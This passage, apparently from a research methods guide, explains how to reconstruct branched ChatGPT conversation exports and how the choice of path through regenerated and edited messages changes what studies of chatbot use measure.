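Even a clean transcript of the current path only approximates what the user saw, because it shows only the thread that was open at the end. In the example, a1, a3 and a4 were also on the user's screen before a5 was. The export also doesn't record how far she scrolled, so she may not have read everything that was displayed.

The message versions a user could return to depended on the device and the date. ChatGPT normally shows small arrows for switching between versions of a message, but many users lost them in 2026. In *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, one user opened the browser's developer tools and found that ChatGPT's servers were still sending the whole tree, including edited versions and their branches. *Urgent regression* (2026) describes arrows that, on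 21 August, came back after an edit and vanished when the page reloaded. In *Version switcher arrows missing*, Tommy30 reported losing a long story, and a reply explained that the arrows appeared only in the browser and the desktop app. Two people with identical mappings may therefore have had access to different text.

*Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* describes a user who edited an early prompt in the mobile app and saw more than 300 later messages disappear from the thread. An ordinary edit would look like this in an app without arrows, though a bug is also possible. The chat's current path would now be very short, and a researcher who used only that path would not know that the user had spent hundreds of messages on the chat.

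The best starting point for reconstructing the model's input for an answer, as opposed to the thread on screen, is the path to that answer, including the hidden nodes. The input for a4 would have contained u1, a2, u2, a3 and u3. Anyone judging whether a4 was a reasonable reply should read it after those messages and not after u4, which the user hadn't written yet.

Hidden nodes can change how a reader interprets an answer. In a sample from the command-line tool's documentation, the custom instructions contain the phrase "Zero restraint", and the assistant begins its answer to a question about Thai bank accounts with "Yup". The sample doesn't prove that the instructions caused the casual tone, but a reader who saw only the question and answer might attribute it to the model when the user may have asked for it. Similarly, if an answer contains a wrong date, the stored search result can show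 whether the model introduced the error or copied it from the source.

Some of what the model received may not be in the conversation. OpenAI's help page on moving conversations between accounts warns that uploading an exported file doesn't transfer custom instructions, memories, or GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose). The mapping may include a copy of the custom instructions as they were at the time, but no source shows that it includes the memories ChatGPT used or the full instructions of a GPT. OpenAI's own instructions to the model may also be missing. In a very long chat, the file has every message, but the model may have received a shortened version of the beginning because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

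For a5 in the version with the savings question, the three records compare like this:

| Item | Seen by the user | In the model's input for a5 | In the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| u1, a2, u4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a1 | Yes, before a2 | Not through the path | Yes |
| u2, a3, u3, a4 | Yes, before the edit | Not through the path | Yes |
| The program's result (n4) | Perhaps, if she opened the details | Yes | Yes |
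| Custom instructions, if she had any | Not in the thread | Yes | Probably, as a hidden node |
| Saved memories, if she had any | Not in the thread | Possibly | Not known |

An analyst can say that a4 wasn't part of the thread that led to a5, but not that a4 had no influence on a5. If ChatGPT saved something from a4 as a memory, the model could have received it again when it wrote a5, even though a4 is on another branch. The user who lost 300 messages reported that ChatGPT's memories still referred to those messages and linked to the conversation. The mapping has no known field that would record whether a memory was used this way.

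## Which path should stand for the conversation when the current node is missing or misleading?

An analyst who wants one thread per conversation has to choose a *canonical path* to represent it. The current path is the usual choice. It can't be used if `current_node` is missing, and it is a poor choice if `current_node` points to a short detour while most of the conversation is on another branch.

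### What the current node records

`current_node` holds one identifier, so it records only the last state of the conversation before the export. In the example its value is a5, and it would still be a5 if the user had spent an hour on a4 and ten seconds on a5.

*ChatGPT Export Format* describes the field both as a pointer to the "active" leaf and as the leaf of the "primary" path. These are the same only if the thread a user last had open is also the main one. That is usually true for some people, such as the user who posted *Please restore the previous chat-branch and prompt-navigation behaviour*, who wrote that they mostly want the edited version of a message.

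Others use branches to keep separate discussions in one chat. *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT* gives the example of a book with 20 chapters. The reader introduces the book, discusses chapter 1, then edits the first prompt to start on chapter 2, and eventually has 20 branches. If the discussions are equally long, the current path contains 5% of the messages. The other 95% are on discarded branches, although the reader never rejected any of them.

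A single edit can have a similar effect. The user in *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* lost sight of more than 300 messages this way. Another user in that thread, and one in *Urgent regression*, found their own missing branches in the export's JSON.

Because the text is still in the export, an analyst can look for these cases using two ratios. The first is the share of a conversation's visible messages that are on the current path, which is 4 out of 9 in the example. The second is the length of the current path divided by the length of the longest path, which is 4 out of 6. If the second ratio is very low, the conversation is worth checking by hand, because the user may have edited an early prompt long after the main discussion.

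### Does the current node move when a user only looks at another version?

Suppose the example user goes back to the top of the chat after reading a5, uses the arrows to look at a1 again, and closes the tab. If ChatGPT saves that switch, `current_node` will be a1, the current path will contain only u1 and a1, and the other seven of the nine messages will be on discarded branches. If ChatGPT saves only new messages, `current_node` will still be a5.

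No source seems to settle which of these happens in ChatGPT. Saving the switch is at least a normal design in other chat software, though that doesn't establish that ChatGPT does it. In ChatJS, switching versions changes the active path and follows the chosen branch down to its latest message. Veryfront's *Switch branch* (2026) documents a request that sets a conversation's `current-node` on the server to a message the caller chooses.

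Users' reports about ChatGPT itself are hard to interpret. In *Urgent regression*, one user was far into an alternative thread one evening and the next day was stuck in a different one. ChatGPT may not have saved their position, but they were also describing a bug. In *Thread "branch" will force switch on new content in other branches*, a user went back to a first answer while ChatGPT was still writing a second, and the page jumped to the second whenever new text arrived. So the thread on the screen can depend on where ChatGPT is writing, but neither user looked at `current_node`.

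Researchers can partly answer this with exports they already have. If only new messages move the current node, it should almost always be the newest leaf. An analyst can count how many of the branched conversations in a collection break this pattern. A few exceptions might come from bad timestamps, or from two answers that ChatGPT was writing at once. If there are many, and the current node is often hours or days older than the newest leaf, then something other than new messages moves it, and switching between versions is the obvious candidate. Finding no exceptions would be weaker evidence that switching doesn't move it, because donors may rarely leave a chat on an older version.

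A fresh export from a test account would be better. In each of the chats below, the tester sends u1, receives a1 and regenerates it to get a2.

| Chat | What the tester does next | Current node if ChatGPT saves switches | Current node if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Closes the chat | a2 | a2 |
| B | Switches to a1 and closes the chat | a1 | a2 |
| C | Switches to a1, sends a prompt, waits for the answer and closes the chat | The new answer | The new answer |
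| D | Sends two more prompts after a2, switches to a1 and back to a2, and closes the chat | The last answer, or a2 | The last answer |

Chat B is the test, and chats A and C are controls, since their results should be the same either way. Chat D shows whether switching branches moves the current node to the end of the branch, as in ChatJS, or only to the message the user selected. If it moves only to the selected message, the current node might not be a leaf, and walking up from it would leave out everything after a2. The tester should note the device, repeat chat B several times, do the same with an edited prompt, and leave all the chats closed until the export arrives.

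The test needs an account that still has the arrows. According to *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, a version history has replaced them, and the user can open another version only as a new chat. In *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, j_dub complained about losing the arrows. One user replied that they still worked in Chrome but not in Edge, and another then reported losing them in both. People in *Urgent regression* got the arrows back by adding `?message` to the end of a chat's URL, which might be enough for a test.

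The loss of the arrows also affects whether the field can indicate a user's preference. A user who had them could return to a preferred version before leaving the chat, and the current path may reflect that choice if ChatGPT saved it. Without them, the user was left with the result of the latest edit or retry, so a current path through u4 is no evidence that she preferred it to u2.

### The rule in Moore and colleagues

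Moore and colleagues published one of the few explicit rules for choosing a path. They studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots and whose logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The participants came from a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and from the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, with a median of 14 messages per conversation and a maximum of 5,067.

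The team wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, and used the language model Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to every message, with the three preceding messages as context. The model marked 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking, and 21.2% of chatbot messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient. On a sample of 560 items, its labels matched the majority of three human raters 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read all 81 messages that the model had marked as expressing suicidal thoughts, and confirmed 69 of them.

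Before any of this, the team had to turn each tree into a list. Their rule has three parts:

1. If the export specifies a current node, follow its parents to the root.
2. Otherwise, find the deepest leaf, the one with the most parent links between it and the root, and follow its parents instead.
3. Leave out nodes with a flag that hides them from the conversation.

The team also writes that regenerating a response creates sibling assistant nodes, a point on which the format guides are vague.

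The rule could apply only to files that contain a tree. Adding up the figures for the individual participants gives this breakdown:

| File type | Participants | Conversations | Messages | Tree in the file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 10 | 4,073 | 354,065 | Yes |
| HTML | 1 | 455 | 14,908 | Possibly |
| DOCX | 2 | 120 | 9,676 | No |
| PDF | 6 | 113 | 12,913 | No |

About 90% of the messages come from JSON files, so the rule matters for nearly all of the data. But 8 of the 19 participants sent only PDF or DOCX files. Whoever made those files had already chosen which versions to include, perhaps without noticing, by printing or copying what was on the screen, and no later analysis can recover the other branches. Five of the eight files contain a single conversation, so somebody probably chose the conversation too.

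The HTML file is a borderline case. The researchers had model names and a time span for that participant, which they lacked for everyone who sent a PDF or DOCX, so the file may have included the underlying data, including the branches, as well as the displayed text.

The rule's weakness is that its first two parts select different kinds of path. For the user who edited an early prompt and lost 300 messages, the rule selects the short thread after the edit if the file has a current node, and the long thread from before the edit if it doesn't. Either choice is defensible, and the long thread is arguably better for research on long delusional spirals, but a dataset that mixes the two has no single definition of a conversation. This hardly matters if only a handful of files needed the fallback, but Moore and colleagues don't give that number when they describe the rule. Any study that uses a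 fallback should report it.

### Fallbacks compared on the example tree

The current node is unusable if the field is absent or empty, or if it refers to a node that isn't in the mapping. The scripts on OpenAI's forum handle this badly. The one in *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* returns an empty list if the field is absent, so a researcher who used it to build a dataset could lose whole conversations without seeing an error. The September 2026 script sorts all the messages by time instead.

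Delete `current_node` from the example, and four simple fallbacks give four different transcripts:

| Fallback | Result | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest leaf | u1, a2, u2, a3, u3, a4 | 6 |
| Latest leaf | u1, a2, u4, a5 | 4 |
| First child at every fork | u1, a1 | 2 |
| All nodes, sorted by time | u1, a1, a2, u2, a3, u3, a4, u4, a5 | 9 |

Only the latest leaf recovers the path that the deleted field marked.

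Falling back to the **deepest leaf** makes sense if the longest thread mattered most to the user. This method needs no timestamps, and it finds the main discussion even if the user later edited a message near the top. It fails when a user abandons a long thread that went wrong and gets what she wanted from a short one.

Choosing the deepest leaf can also fail because nodes that aren't prompts add to a path's length. In the version of the example with the savings question, five nodes of reasoning, code and other output come between u4 and a5. The leaf a5 is then nine links from the root and a4 is only six, so a5 is chosen because the model ran a program, even though the path to a4 has more prompts. Counting only the visible prompts on each path avoids this.

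Ties are also common. If a user regenerates the last answer in a chat and then leaves, both answers are equally deep. The rule Moore and colleagues describe doesn't specify which to choose, so the result would depend on how the code searches the tree. Taking the newer answer is a sensible tiebreaker.

Choosing the **latest leaf** assumes that the user left the chat open on the thread with the newest message. This is probably right most of the time, since ChatGPT shows a new answer as it arrives. The method still works if the export has lost a5, because u4 is then the newest leaf and belongs to the same thread. It fails if the user switched to an older version before leaving and ChatGPT saved the switch. It can also fail if timestamps are wrong or missing, as they often are for tool results. The analyst can then start from the newest visible message that has a date and follow its branch to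 the end. If two sibling answers have nearly the same time, their order in the `children` list is a better guide.

**Taking the first child** at every fork keeps the original version, on the assumption that later versions are corrections or extras. This path often stops at an answer the user replaced, so it is useless for measuring how long conversations last and tends to do worst with the users who regenerate most. Its one good use is finding the model's first answer to an opening prompt.

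**Sorting by time** treats the conversation as a log, a plain record of events in order. As tianpan.co's *The Conversation Tree Your Server Stored As A Log* (2026) explains, chat software often lets users navigate a tree while the server appends every message, edit and new answer to a log. The nine-message list is an accurate log of the example but wrong as a transcript, because u4 comes straight after a4 and looks like a reply to it.

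An automatic coder given three messages of context would code a5 from u3, a4 and u4, but the thread that led to a5 was u1, a2 and u4.

For a study that otherwise uses current paths, the latest leaf is the best of these fallbacks because, like the current node, it is meant to identify where the user was last. The deepest leaf suits a study that defined the conversation from the start as its longest thread. Such a study should apply that rule to every conversation, including those with a current node.

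Researchers can also test fallbacks on their own data by taking branched conversations with a usable current node, hiding that field from the program, and counting how often each fallback finds the path the current node identifies. They should exclude conversations without forks, since every rule that selects a path gets those right. A high score is encouraging but not conclusive, because conversations with no current node may be unusual in other ways. For example, they might come from one period or one type of chat.

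### Reconstructing the thread at a given moment

A study can use a separate path for each prompt instead of choosing one for the whole conversation. Following the parent links up from a prompt gives the thread that the prompt continued. In the example, u3 has the ancestors u1, a2, u2 and a3, so a3 was the last answer in the thread the user had open when she sent u3, although it is now on a discarded branch. `current_node` can't provide this information.

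Going through the four prompts gives a series of snapshots:

| Prompt | Thread it continued | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | None | The chat began here |
| u2 | u1, a2 | The user went on from a2, not from a1 |
| u3 | u1, a2, u2, a3 | a3 was in the open thread |
| u4 | u1, a2 | The new version replaced u2 and everything after it |

The user created u4 by editing u2. The ancestors of u4 are the thread that the new version continued, but she was viewing a different thread just before the edit. She must have had u2 in front of her to edit it, and only one thread ran through u2, so she was probably looking at the thread that ended with a4. If there had been three versions of the prompt, the tree wouldn't show which one she had opened for editing.

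If the timestamps are reliable, the analyst can apply the same idea to any point in time by taking the path to the newest visible message created by then. Just after a1 arrived, the thread was u1, a1. Just after a4, it was u1, a2, u2, a3, u3, a4. At the time of the export, this method gives the same result as the latest-leaf fallback and has the same weakness, since the user may have switched versions without sending anything. The ancestors of a prompt are firmer evidence because they depend on the parent links and on the user having sent that prompt.

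The inference that a user saw the messages above her prompt is strongest for the answer directly above it. She had that thread open and had usually just received that answer, though she may not have read it to the end. The inference gets weaker further up the thread. A prompt at the end of a 400-message thread doesn't show that its author saw the first ten messages that day. Since 21 August 2026, OpenAI has loaded long chats on the web in sections, so the early messages may not even have been on the page.

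Answers that end a branch (a1, a4 and a5 in the example) have no later prompt to suggest that the user saw them. Her request for a replacement suggests she saw a1, and her edit to a prompt further up the same thread suggests she saw a4. For a5, we know only that ChatGPT produced it. She may have closed the tab before it finished.

The parent link can also be misleading. If an export puts a user's next prompt beside an answer instead of under it, that prompt's ancestors leave out text that was already on the screen. Chats made with "Branch in new chat" contain copied prompts, which aren't evidence that the user wrote anything in that chat, so the analyst should take snapshots only from the prompts after the copied part.

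Interface bugs are harder to allow for. In *Thread "branch" will force switch on new content in other branches*, the page moved to another branch against the user's wishes, and someone typing then could have sent a prompt to the wrong thread. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*, one user wrote that their third branch seemed to be responding to the second. The display may have mixed up the branches, or the model may have received text from outside the path, possibly through a memory. If an answer refers to something that appears only on another branch, an analyst should treat the answer's ancestors as an incomplete record of what the model received.

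### Which text for which question

The right choice depends mostly on whether the study is about the end of the conversation, one moment in it, or everything that happened.

| Research question | Text to use |
|---|---|
| What would the user find on reopening the chat? | The current path, or the latest leaf if there is no current node |
| Was a particular answer reasonable? | That answer and its ancestors, including hidden nodes |
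| What was the user responding to in a particular prompt? | The ancestors of that prompt |
| How long did anyone stay with one line of discussion? | The path with the most visible prompts |
| How many prompts did the user send, and when? | Every prompt once, sorted by time |
| What does the model say before the user asks for another version? | The first answer to every prompt, on all branches |
| Did the user ever receive a certain kind of advice? | Every answer once, each with its own ancestors as context |

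For the last question, a single path can be the wrong unit. If a4 contains dangerous medical advice and a5 doesn't, a researcher who reads only the current path would conclude that the user never received that advice. The prompt u3 wouldn't prove that she saw a4, because she sent u3 before a4 was written, but her later edit further up the same thread makes it likely. The effect of such omissions on a study's figures depends on how often people branch and what the abandoned branches contain.

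For the reader with 20 chapters in one chat, it is probably best to treat each branch as a separate conversation. Each branch starts with a different version of the first prompt, so the branches share no messages and nothing would be counted twice. If branches share a beginning, as the three in the example do, the analyst can still read each path in full but should count the shared messages only once.

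The dataset should include a column, alongside the node identifiers, recording which rule selected each path. Other researchers can then rerun the analysis with a different rule, or exclude the conversations that needed a fallback, without asking the donors for their files again.

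## How does the choice of path change what a study measures?

Suppose the user in the example believes a false claim, and two of the five answers, a2 and a5, endorse it. A researcher measuring how often the model endorses false claims could get 33%, 40%, 50% or 100% from this one conversation, depending on which answers they count.

### Four units of analysis

| Unit | Answers in the count | Endorsements | Rate |
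|---|---|---|---|
| Current path | a2, a5 | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Deepest path | a2, a3, a4 | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Every node once | a1, a2, a3, a4, a5 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Every root-to-leaf path | a1; a2, a3, a4; a2, a5 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The first three rates describe the thread the user left open, the longest thread, and everything the model wrote, respectively. The 50% rate doesn't describe any such set of messages, because it counts a2 twice, once on the path to leaf a4 and once on the path to leaf a5.

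Researchers may still want to use every path, because each one is a complete transcript that a human rater or a language model can read from the beginning. But this can duplicate many answers. If a user regenerates the last answer four times in a chat with 50 prompts, the model has written 54 answers, but the five paths contain 250, because each of the first 49 answers appears five times. The sample looks almost five times as large as it is, and a confidence interval calculated as if the 250 answers were independent will be much too narrow.

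The fix is to give each appearance of a node a weight of 1 divided by the number of paths it is on. Let L(n) be the number of leaves at or below node n:

- L(n) = 1 if n is a leaf
- L(n) = the sum of L(c) over the children c of n, if it isn't

A node appears on L(n) paths, so if each appearance counts as 1/L(n), the node counts once in total. In the example, L is 3 for u1, 2 for a2 and 1 for every other message. The endorsements add up to 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, and the answers add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5. The result is 2/5, the same as counting every node once.

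The two methods can give different results if a rater labels whole transcripts. The rater might mark a2 as an endorsement when reading the path to a5 but not when reading the path to a4, where the later messages change its apparent meaning. Weighting then counts a2 as half an endorsement. If the analyst excludes some paths from the dataset, L(n) should count only the paths that remain.

Counting every node once gives a lot of weight to users who regenerate often, since someone who regenerates one answer 20 times contributes 21 answers to a single prompt. To measure how the model responds to a typical prompt, an analyst can average the answers to each prompt and then average over the prompts. In the example, u1 scores 1/2, u2 and u3 score 0, and u4 scores 1, for a rate of 37.5%.

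Adding branches can raise or lower a rate, but it can change a measure such as whether a conversation contains at least one endorsement only from no to yes. The share of conversations with at least one endorsement is therefore at least as high over all nodes as on any single path. In the example conversation, the answer is yes under all four units.

### Length, time and replies

The path also affects measures that don't depend on message content. For illustration, the example messages have these times, in minutes and seconds: u1 at 0:00, a1 at 0:10, a2 at 0:50, u2 at 2:00, a3 at 2:10, u3 at 5:00, a4 at 5:10, u4 at 9:00 and a5 at 9:10.

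| Measure | Current path | Deepest path | Every node once | Every path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Prompts | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Pairs of a prompt and its answer | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Active time | 1:00 | 5:10 | 9:10 | 6:20 |

Even counting every node once gives two possible lengths in turns. The user sent four prompts but received five answers, because a regeneration adds an answer without adding a prompt. A study that counts prompts will report four turns, and one that counts prompt-answer pairs will report five.

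Active time is the measure in the table most sensitive to the choice of path. The figures use a rule from *Process chatgpt conversations.json into the length of time of conversations* (dfeldman, 2024), a short script that adds up the gaps between neighbouring messages and leaves out any gap longer than five minutes as idle time. On the current path, u4 directly follows a2 after a gap of more than eight minutes, so the rule counts the whole discussion from u2 to a4 as idle time.

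The script avoids this problem because it sorts the timestamps of all the nodes together, which gives 9:10. Mixing the branches is correct here, since the user spent that time in the chat whichever branch she was on. The exception is history copied by "Branch in new chat", which would count twice if it kept its original timestamps.

The time from the first message to the last depends less on the choice of path. It is 9:10 both on the current path and over all nodes, because both start with u1 and end with a5. But if the user edits the first prompt, the current path starts at the edit and omits everything before it.

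Turn-to-turn analyses, which examine how a user responds to an answer, can miss responses or pair them with the wrong answer. In the example, the parent links give three responses: u2 and u4 both respond to a2, and u3 responds to a3. The current path includes only u4. A list sorted by time includes all three but pairs u4 with a4. Suppose a4 ended with an offer to draft an email and u4 was about something else. A study of the sorted list would record that the user ignored the offer, even though she had gone back to rewrite an earlier question.

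Sorting by time also misplaces messages in studies of how conversations develop. Message a5 is ninth in the sorted list but fourth in its own thread. If models endorsed more false claims after edits, a researcher using the sorted list could mistake this for an effect of conversation length.

### InVivoGPT

*Bowling with ChatGPT* uses InVivoGPT, one of the largest collections of donated exports, with 138,231 conversations and 825,672 turns from 300 people. The paper defines a turn as one prompt and one response but doesn't mention regenerations, edits or the choice of a path, so readers can't tell from the text whether the example would count as two, three, four or five turns.

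The team may have followed the current node and thought it too routine to mention, so the omission isn't evidence of a mistake. The paper links to its code on GitHub, where readers can check.

Some of the results probably hold whether or not discarded branches are counted. InVivoGPT averages 6.0 turns per conversation, compared with 2.6 for the most active users in WildChat, a dataset from a third-party chatbot service built on OpenAI's models. Discarded branches could explain that whole difference only if they contained more than half of InVivoGPT's turns.

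The results on steering depend more directly on the order of messages. The researchers had GPT-4o read each answer with the user's next message and decide whether the user had taken up a suggestion from the model. Users took one up in 18.3% of turns and passed one over in another 24.6%. If the turns were in time order with the branches mixed, some of the passed-over suggestions would come from false pairs like a4 and u4. If the turns came from current paths, the pairs would be real, but the count would miss any suggestion that a user took up and later removed from the current path by editing.

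The choice of path also affects which conversations enter this analysis, which covers only those with more than one turn. If a user asks a question, follows up twice, and then rewrites the first question, the current path has a single turn, so an analysis of that path excludes the conversation.

In the main finding on steering, the share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% before GPT-4o to almost 50% after it. Choosing a different path can change a conversation's label only if the conversation has forks. If the earlier figure was about right, branch handling could explain the whole rise only if it changed the labels of nearly two in five later conversations. That seems unlikely, though it quite possibly had a smaller effect on the size of the increase.

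The choice of path can also affect which conversations a language model can label. The study lost 246 conversations because GPT-4o returned nothing for those that exceeded its input limit and gave unusable output for some others. Putting every branch into one list makes a conversation longer, so heavily branched chats would be more likely to exceed the limit and be left out.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, which uses data from 80 of the same donors, shows that using the parent links can avoid some of these problems. The researchers started at each point where ChatGPT saved a memory about the user and followed the `parent` field back to the model's message, then to the prompt that had triggered it. This method finds the right prompt on any branch, while a sorted list might not.

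The study reports 2,050 such prompts among 22,971 turns, or about 9%. The percentage is only meaningful if both numbers cover the same branches. If the study searched the whole mapping for memories but counted turns only on the current paths, the percentage would be too high. Regenerations could also inflate it. If ChatGPT saved a memory with both a1 and a2, both entries would lead back to u1, which could then be counted twice. The paper's description of its dataset doesn't cover either case.

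### Counting queries in GPTFootprint

In *GPTFootprint*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a browser extension that shows people how much energy and water their ChatGPT use consumes. Nine students used it for a week. To see whether they used ChatGPT less, the researchers gave them a notebook (a small program that runs in the browser) that counted the queries in their exports for the trial week and the week before. The students reported only the totals, so the researchers never saw their conversations.

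The paper prints the notebook's code, which goes through every node in the mapping and counts each message with the role `user` by its date. The code doesn't select a path, so it would count four queries in the example.

For a study of energy use, counting all four prompts is much better than counting only the two on the current path, because the servers did the work for u2 and u3 whether or not the user kept the answers. The count still misses regenerations, which use energy but add no prompt. At the paper's estimate of 2.9 watt-hours per query, four prompts come to 11.6 watt-hours and five answers to 14.5, so the notebook's method would underestimate the example's energy use by a fifth. Counting answers instead of prompts would fix this.

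The notebook could also count custom instructions as a query if they had a date in either week. If they had no date, the notebook would stop with an error.

The extension counts queries differently for the figures it displays, adding one whenever the browser sends a successful request to the address that handles ChatGPT conversations. Regenerating an answer probably sends such a request too, in which case the extension would count five queries in the example and the notebook four. The researchers logged the extension's counts during the trial, so comparing them with the notebook's totals for that week would give a rough estimate of how often the students regenerated answers. The paper doesn't make this comparison.

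In such a small sample, one person's editing habits could change the result. The total rose from 113 queries in the week before the trial to 134 during it. One participant, who went from 1 query to 16, accounts for 15 of the 21 additional queries. She attributed her increase to "necessary writing". The total doesn't show whether she sent 16 separate requests or kept rewriting a few. Graves and colleagues attribute the overall increase to the small sample and short trial, which seems right.

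### A flat table in the repair-literacy study

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* examined how 36 students dealt with ChatGPT's mistakes, a skill it calls repair literacy. The researchers turned the exports into a table with five columns: user, session title, session identifier, time and text. None of these columns identifies a message or its parent, so anyone working from the table alone can sort the messages by time but can't rebuild the tree.

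This matters more here than in most studies because regenerating and editing are ways of repairing a bad answer. The study identified repairs by their wording, such as "wrong" (80 messages), "rewrite" (56) and "try again" (6). A student who clicked the button for a new answer instead of typing "try again" would have left no such words.

An edited question could also be misread. If the table includes all branches, a student who rewrote a question would appear to have asked two similar questions in a row. If it includes only current paths, the first version is missing and the student appears to have asked a good question on the first try. The paper doesn't mention regenerations or edits, so it isn't clear which case applies. Its findings about what students type when an answer is wrong hold in both cases, but its counts can't show how often students tried to repair an answer in total, including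 by regenerating or editing.

The study also interprets how some conversations end. In several cases, students left without arguing after receiving an unverifiable answer. A branch can also end without a reply when the user hasn't left. The example's longest thread stops at a4, which looks like an exit, but the user went back up the chat and continued from u4.

It is unclear whether the paper's 10,536 messages include ChatGPT's answers. The paper describes them as prompts in one place, but its phrase counts include 415 cases of "I apologize" from ChatGPT. The average of 6.5 messages per chat could therefore mean six or seven prompts, or about three prompts with their answers.

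Durations are hard to compare too. The students' chats lasted 13.2 minutes on average, while the conversations in InVivoGPT averaged 16.6 hours. Neither paper gives a formula for duration. Branches are unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the studies probably treat idle time differently, or a few chats that people returned to over several months raised the InVivoGPT average.

The researchers plan to release the table without identifying details. Two more columns, with random codes for each message and its parent, would let others reconstruct the branches without revealing anything about what the students wrote.

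### How public scripts mix branches

Many people start analysing an export with a script from the web, and several public scripts loop over the mapping. *A method to get easily parsable conversations from a ChatGPT data export* (lukestanley, 2024) does this and keeps only each message's role and text, so nobody can separate the branches afterwards.

A similar script by remorses (2024), in *Convert Openai ChatGPT exported data to csv*, writes the first ten messages of each conversation into columns numbered from 0 to 9. The columns don't include roles, so a researcher might assume that even numbers are prompts and odd numbers are answers. One regeneration is enough to break this. If the file lists the example's messages in order of creation, the columns look like this:

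| Column | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message | u1 | a1 | a2 | u2 | a3 | u3 | a4 | u4 | a5 |
| Assumed role | Prompt | Answer | Prompt | Answer | Prompt | Answer | Prompt | Answer | Prompt |

Every message from a2 onwards has the wrong role. A count of the model's false claims would miss both endorsements and might include the user's statements instead.

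These scripts also rely on the order of nodes in the file. In the forum thread *How can I extract all conversations from my ChatGPT .json export files*, a user posted a script that ChatGPT had suggested. A comment in the script warns that the items may be unordered, but the loop still reads them in file order.

Sorting messages by timestamp makes their order more reliable but doesn't separate the branches. Scott Logic's *Extracting data from AI models* (2025) describes a script that extracts all the messages in a conversation and sorts them this way. The resulting files are meant for reading and as a basis for searching old chats, and they work well for that because a search should cover every branch. They would be poorly suited to studying how users respond to answers.

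### Donation software

Data donation software can determine which path a study uses before the researchers see any data. *Chatbot Data Donation Tool*, a browser extension with a Stanford contact address, collects people's chat histories from chatbot websites. Its Chrome Web Store description doesn't mention branches. An extension that copies the text on the page would get only the displayed thread, but one that reads the data ChatGPT sends to the browser could get the whole tree.

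Tools that take the export file have an advantage because the conversation JSON contains the branches, so researchers can still choose a path after they receive the data. Epoch AI's upload page, for example, extracts this JSON from the archive on the user's own computer and sends only that, leaving out images, audio and billing data. The upload instructions don't explain how the tool counts branched conversations.

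A tool that has to remove text for privacy can still preserve a conversation's branching structure. It could replace the text of a discarded branch with its length and keep each message's identifiers, role and time. Researchers could then measure how much the conversation branched without reading the prompts that a donor rewrote.

### How common are forks?

All of these effects depend on how much of the data is on discarded branches. Let d be the share of all answers that are on discarded branches. Then:

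rate over all answers = rate on current paths + d × (rate on discarded branches − rate on current paths)

In the example, d is 3/5. The rate is 100% on the current path and 0% on the discarded branches, so the rate over all answers is 100% − 60% = 40%.

The formula also implies that switching from current paths to all answers can't change a rate by more than d, because two rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points. If 2% of the answers in a collection are on discarded branches, the rate can move by at most two points. That hardly matters for a behaviour that occurs in a quarter of answers, but it matters a lot for a rare one, because a rate of 0.5% on current paths could be almost 2.5% over all answers.

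The InVivoGPT, GPTFootprint and repair-literacy papers don't report how many conversations had forks or how many answers were on discarded branches. The researchers could calculate both numbers from the original exports, as could anyone else with a collection of donated files.

The share of conversations with a fork can be high while d, the share of answers on discarded branches, is low, so the fork share isn't enough on its own. For example, a dataset might have 1,000 conversations with five answers each on the current path. If the user regenerated one answer once in 100 of them, 10% of conversations have a fork, but only 100 of the 5,100 answers are on discarded branches, so d is about 2%. A single chat in which an early edit took 300 messages off the current path would add about 150 discarded answers, more than all 100 regenerations.

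For the same reason, researchers should check whether a few donors account for most of the branching. They should also leave out forks that no user created.

### What to report

A methods section needs only a few sentences to make the treatment of branches clear. It should cover:

- the rule that selected the path, and how many conversations needed a fallback
- the definition of a message and a turn, including what happens to regenerated answers and to prompts without a reply
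- the share of conversations with forks, and the share of prompts and answers that are not on the chosen path
- whether the study removed copied history
- the main result for at least one other unit

Here is an example with invented numbers:

> We followed parent links from the current node in 4,980 conversations and from the latest leaf in the other 20. A turn is a visible prompt and its answer on that path. Users regenerated or edited at least once in 11% of conversations, and 6% of all answers were not on the chosen paths. We removed copied history from 14 conversations. The endorsement rate was 8.1% on the chosen paths and 8.4% over all answers.

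The rate on the discarded branches, calculated from these figures, is about 13%. The overall result barely depends on the path, but the discarded answers endorsed false claims noticeably more often than those on the chosen paths. Reporting only the 8.1% would have hidden that difference.

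## What can sibling answers show about how variable a model is?

When the example user regenerated a1, ChatGPT answered u1 again with the same conversation before it, producing a2. A language model builds an answer piece by piece and chooses each piece partly at random, so the second answer can differ from the first. If nothing else changed in between, any difference between a1 and a2 is due to chance, and many such pairs would show how variable the model's behaviour is.

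Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a model can produce independent answers to one question, whereas a person can't completely forget an earlier answer before giving another. Donated exports contain accidental repeats of this kind, on questions that people really had. Nobody controlled the conditions, so the analyst has to check them afterwards.

### When do siblings count as repeats?

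| Condition | What to check in the export | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | `model_slug` of both answers | A new version under the old name |
| No added instruction | Hidden nodes and metadata that differ between the answers | An instruction that the export omits |
| Same tools and settings | Reasoning and tool nodes on both branches | The amount of randomness, saved memories, OpenAI's own instructions to the model |
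| Little time in between | `create_time` of both answers | An update that happened in the gap |

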